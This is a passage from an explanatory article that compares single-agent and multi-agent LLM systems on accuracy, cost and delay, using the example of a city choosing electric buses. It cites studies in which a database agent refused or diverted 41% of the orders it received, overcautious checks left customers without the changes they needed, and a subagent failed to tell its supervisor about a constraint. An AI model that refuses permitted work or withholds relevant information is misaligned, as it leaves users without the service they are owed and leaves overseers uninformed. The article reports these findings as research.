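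Experts working alone judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. In three later rounds, they audited verdicts from increasingly capable checkers. Each checker gave evidence for its verdict. When the verdict conflicted with the claim's current label, an expert decided which was better supported.

| Experts' task | Known-answer claims judged correctly | Claims that needed work | Share of expert time |
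|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit SmolAgents, a general agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

At first, the experts had to find and read the relevant literature themselves and notice what was wrong with a plausible sentence. In the audits, they received a specific objection with sources and compared it with the reasons for the existing label. They could also concentrate on the disputed claims, so three rounds of auditing took only about half as much time as judging every claim alone.

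The published percentages for individual claims correspond to the counts below, which match the first audit round.

| Expert alone | Checker | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts used their own judgment rather than simply deferring to the checker. They changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where the checker was right and they had been wrong, and kept their view in 19 of the 23 where it was wrong and they had been right. Together they got 80.4% right, more than the checker alone (72.7%) or the experts alone. But the audit never produced the right answer on the 16 claims that both had gotten wrong. Correcting those would require a checker that could find better evidence.

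The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% doesn't isolate the effect of auditing. The experts returned to the same claims several times, and no comparison group spent the extra time rechecking without help. The checkers also improved from round to round. Because 84% of the known-answer claims contained a planted error, an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The 60.8% mainly reflects how often experts accepted planted errors, and they might do better or worse on the ordinary claims in a report.

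For the bus order, the city could have its engineer judge the main claims first, then show the engineer the checker's evidence wherever the two disagree. The experts in the study followed the same sequence. An engineer who saw the checker's verdict first might defer to it more often, but the study had no group that did so.

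## When dividing the work lowers quality

Each boundary between stages gives a system a chance to catch an error, but each model call has to pass its findings to the next, and information can get lost. A single model that keeps everything in one context avoids these handoffs. It also needs no manager, no repeated instructions and no final call to merge reports. In some recent comparisons, one agent did as well as a team, or better, when both had the same amount of computation.

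### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a report on another city's winter trial states that the buses covered their routes as long as the temperature stayed above −10 °C. A subagent reads the report and returns "the range is adequate". The call that writes the recommendation receives only that sentence. This city has about ten days colder than that each winter, and on those days the buses may run out of charge. A single agent with the trial report and the city's temperatures in the same context could have compared the two. The subagent had little reason to keep the condition if nobody had told it how cold this city gets.

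Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the general argument with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context, and M the messages that one stage writes from C for the next. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Whatever a later stage can do with the summary, a model with the full context could also do, by writing the same summary and continuing from there. The lowest error rate possible with C is therefore never higher than the lowest possible with M.

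This argument assumes an ideal reader. Real models overlook things in long contexts, and may do better with a good summary than with forty pages. Liu and colleagues' system, for example, answered more questions correctly when a rule limited which summaries each step received. The argument also assumes that the messages come only from C. If subagents open pages that a single agent would not have reached, their summaries can include facts missing from the single agent's context.

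*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a research system that tries to limit the information lost in both directions between a main agent and its subagents. The main agent gives each subagent a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints that still apply. The subagent returns its findings with citations and any remaining uncertainty, and a checker sends the report back if it lacks support or doesn't cover the assignment. In the bus case, the assignment would include the city's coldest temperatures, and the subagent would report "adequate above −10 °C, no data below".

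### One agent and several with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the argument with computation held equal by setting the same limit on reasoning text for a single agent and for five kinds of team. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions, from FRAMES and MuSiQue, required the models to recall and link several facts without searching.

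In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, a separate call works on each step and passes a message to the next, and a final call writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer and criticise each other before another call decides. The team with parallel roles includes two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two question sets.

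| Limit on reasoning, in tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

A limit of 100 tokens leaves no room for useful reasoning, so the first row is of little use for comparing the systems. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. Its lead over the sequential team stayed at about 4 points from 1,000 tokens, but its lead over the other two almost disappeared at the highest limits. The single agent also used less of its token allowance. It did not lead in every case. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%.

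With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and the reverse was true on 72. In 23 of those 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake on 9 questions. More often, the team never found the right answer, which Tran and Kiela attribute to its drifting away from the question.

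They also damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received, to see when the single agent would lose its advantage. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking 70% of the tokens also put the team ahead, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not. Of these changes, adding irrelevant sentences is the most similar to giving the agent ordinary search results, so the experiment gives only weak support for using a team just because the agent has many pages to read.

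### A comparison across six kinds of task

In the revised version of their scaling study, Kim and colleagues compared agents that could use tools. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements. The arrangements were a single agent; independent agents whose answers a final call joined without comparing them; a centralised team under a lead agent; a decentralised team that debated; and a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised teams. The table covers five of the six benchmarks and shows changes relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

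| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
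| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Over all six benchmarks and all kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

Judging from the logs, the results may differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. A question about a company splits into regulatory news, official filings and effects on operations, which three agents can study at the same time. In PlanCraft, each move changes what the player can do next. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although one agent could see both at once.

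In the fitted statistical model, adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The rule is less secure than this record suggests, because each combination used only 20 tasks, which leaves a typical score uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The threshold also depends on how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's score. That interaction was statistically significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

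A single agent's score is also a poor guide to whether dividing the work will help, without some knowledge of the task. Single agents averaged 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and almost the same on Finance Agent. On Terminal-Bench, a centralised team lowered the score by 19.2%.

### What "17 times" means

In the same study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a centralised team, whose lead agent checks the others' work, held this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that unchecked agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent already failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even agents that always failed would fail less than twice as often.

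The figures are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The ratios of failure rates are far smaller. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, 1.01 times as often as the single agent.

Amplification also did not significantly predict performance in the study's own model (p = 0.658). It did in combination with the single agent's score (p = 0.022), but that result would not be significant after correcting for the 19 predictors tested. Kim and colleagues used one amplification figure per arrangement for all benchmarks, so the model had only five amplification values and could hardly separate their effect from those of other differences between arrangements. Centralised teams did better than independent ones on average, but the lead agent also assigned the work,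 so its checking may not be the reason.

### Failures at the handover

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records from multi-agent systems into 14 types. In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number but didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask for clarification, and the login failed.

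Withheld information made up less than 1% of the failures, and failing to ask for clarification about 7%. Missing or incomplete checks accounted for 8.2% and incorrect checks for 9.1%. The true share of lost conditions may be higher than the first figure, because an annotator can easily miss what a fluent statement such as "the range is adequate" leaves out. Other types of failure, such as repeating a step, also occur in single agents, so the totals don't measure the harm from dividing the work. The systems ran on models from the GPT-4o period.

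In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the team, a planner talked to the customer, a second agent carried out instructions in the database, and a third advised on company policy. All three used the same model. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower.

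The database agent carried out only 25% of the planner's 2,744 orders exactly as written. The system corrected another 13% that named a nonexistent tool and 19% that used the wrong names for a tool's inputs. The database agent refused or diverted a further 41%. The main cause was that the planner wrote its orders without the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had.

Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a fault and repeat the experiment. Their fix raised the share of orders carried out exactly to 13 of 18 in a small trial, but they did not rerun the full test. The 28-point loss is therefore better evidence about this design than about teams in general. The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. With a different model, the tie became a 10-point gain for the team.

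### Money, delay and false alarms

In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. For the same number of tokens, the centralised team had 21.5 successes for every 67.7 the single agent had. Since their overall success rates were nearly equal, at 46.3% and 46.6%, these figures imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens and gained nothing on average. That is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' description of the budgets as matched.

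More computation doesn't always fix a team's problems. Yang and Shi removed the token limit for three combinations where the single agent scored about 45% or less. At best, the team then matched the single agent's score but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

Dividing the work can save time if subagents run in parallel, but the main agent has to wait for the slowest one. Wu and colleagues therefore measure delay as

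delay = main agent's steps + sum over rounds of delegation of the longest subagent's steps.

Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and sends out four subagents. Those researching price, range and running costs take 8, 10 and 12 steps, but the one researching the grid connection takes 30. The system does 70 steps of work with a delay of 40 steps, so it is 1.75 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. If each subagent took 15 steps, the delay would be 25 steps and the system would be 2.8 times as fast. Adding subagents to research bus prices would not shorten the wait for the grid connection. The formula ignores differences in how long steps take and the time spent passing messages.

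A team of agents is usually slower than a single agent when the stages run one after another. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*, a 2026 paper, reports the developers' test of their own platform on 300 requests. The platform answered 95.3% correctly, compared with 72.7% for a single agent, but took 23.8 seconds instead of 15.2. That improvement would be worth the extra nine seconds to a city deciding on a bus order, but might not be to someone clicking through a sales dashboard.

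Checks can also make a system too cautious. Yang and Shi's team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Other failures turned into conversations that used up the budget or ended without a change the customer needed. A research system can fail in the same way if its checkers raise so many objections that the report leaves out sound advice.

### When division pays

These effects fit into one calculation. Let p be the chance that a single pass gets the answer right. Suppose that dividing and checking the work fixes a share d of wrong answers, that false alarms spoil a share f of right ones, and that handovers spoil a further share h. If false alarms and handovers spoil different answers, the chance of a right answer changes by

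Δ = (1 − p)d − p(f + h).

If a wrong answer causes a loss of L and dividing the work adds c in money and delay, dividing it is worthwhile when L × Δ is greater than c.

Δ is positive only when p is below d ÷ (d + f + h). With d = 0.5, f = 0.05 and h = 0.10, that limit is 77%. Dividing the work would then add 11 percentage points to the accuracy of a single pass that is right 60% of the time, and subtract 8.5 points from one that is right 90% of the time. For the threshold to be 45%, d would have to be about 0.8 times (f + h). These values differ between systems, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold everywhere.

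Separable sub-questions keep h low, because little has to pass between the calls. A cheap, reliable check raises d and lowers f and c. Costly errors raise L. If choosing the wrong buses costs 9 million euros, an improvement of 0.1 percentage points is worth 9,000 euros, far more than the model calls are likely to cost. But a high L also makes a negative Δ worse, so a large contract doesn't justify a team that loses more right answers than it gains.

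The bus question has parts of both kinds.

| Part of the work | What the other parts need from it | Check | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding purchase prices | A few figures with dates and sources | Compare with the price list | Separate context |
| Finding winter range | The range, with temperature, hills and heaters | Compare with the trial report | Separate context that includes the city's conditions |
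| Working out the depot's power demand | The energy use on a cold day and the timetable | Recalculate with a program | After the range research, with its full results |
| Weighing the findings | Everything that could change the advice | Difficult and partly a matter of judgement | One context with the decisive passages, then an outside reviewer |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, adds that dividing work is easiest to defend when the agents really differ, for example in their permissions, models or expertise. An agent with access to the utility's internal records can contribute information that the other agents lack.

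The strongest recent result in favour of teams comes from tasks that are very easy to check. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks, such as speeding up code or formalising a proof, in which a program scores every attempt. With 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their best scores were 27% higher on average. Longer sessions helped much less. On one task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours gained 5.4 points with the same total agent time.

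Every agent in these teams worked on the whole task rather than a part of it, and could read the others' notes on a forum. Results got worse when a manager assigned the work. One team of 100 also scored below ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. A research system could also have its agents share notes, but no program can score ten bus reports and pick the best.

### Do stronger models gain less?

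A stronger model has a higher p, which leaves less to gain, as with checkers. But it may write better summaries and check work more accurately, which would lower h and raise d. People also tend to give stronger models harder questions, which lowers p.

On a fixed task, the gain from dividing the work can disappear when the model is stronger. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested a system that checks and repairs the syntax of formal models. The system raised the share of valid results from 50% to 100% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% with Qwen3-max, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% without it. Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they switched to a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams added little on tasks that were easy for the model, but still helped clearly on hard ones.

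The results for web research are less clear. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. With the best of four teams, GPT-5.2's score rose only from 45% to 48%, but Gemini 3.0 Pro's rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. Choosing the best team after seeing the scores makes all these gains look larger than they are.

R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a related test of finding facts on the web. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team, while the stronger Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and 93.3%. The stronger model gained slightly more, although both models scored far above 45%. The published table does not indicate that the teams had the same budget as the single agents.

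Unequal budgets are a common problem in such comparisons, including Microsoft's test of Critique. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports that an open-source system with a supervising agent scored 11.67 points higher than the benchmark's simpler set-up on 24 research tasks. The supervised system also explored more material, and the paper calls for comparisons with matched budgets.

Even a well-controlled comparison can make the gain seem to shrink when it doesn't. If a single agent gets lucky in a test, its score goes up and the team's measured advantage goes down. Yang and Shi show that a line fitted to such data has an expected slope of about

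λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences in ability. If the true slope is zero and λ is 0.8, the fitted slope is −0.2. To avoid this, they measured each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks. The slope was then −0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so their data can't show whether stronger models gain less.

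The evidence suggests that whether dividing the work helps more likely depends on how hard the task is for the model than on a fixed threshold. A stronger model may no longer need a separate call to check the units in a table of running costs, but having several agents search the records of dozens of bus operators at once may still turn up more information.
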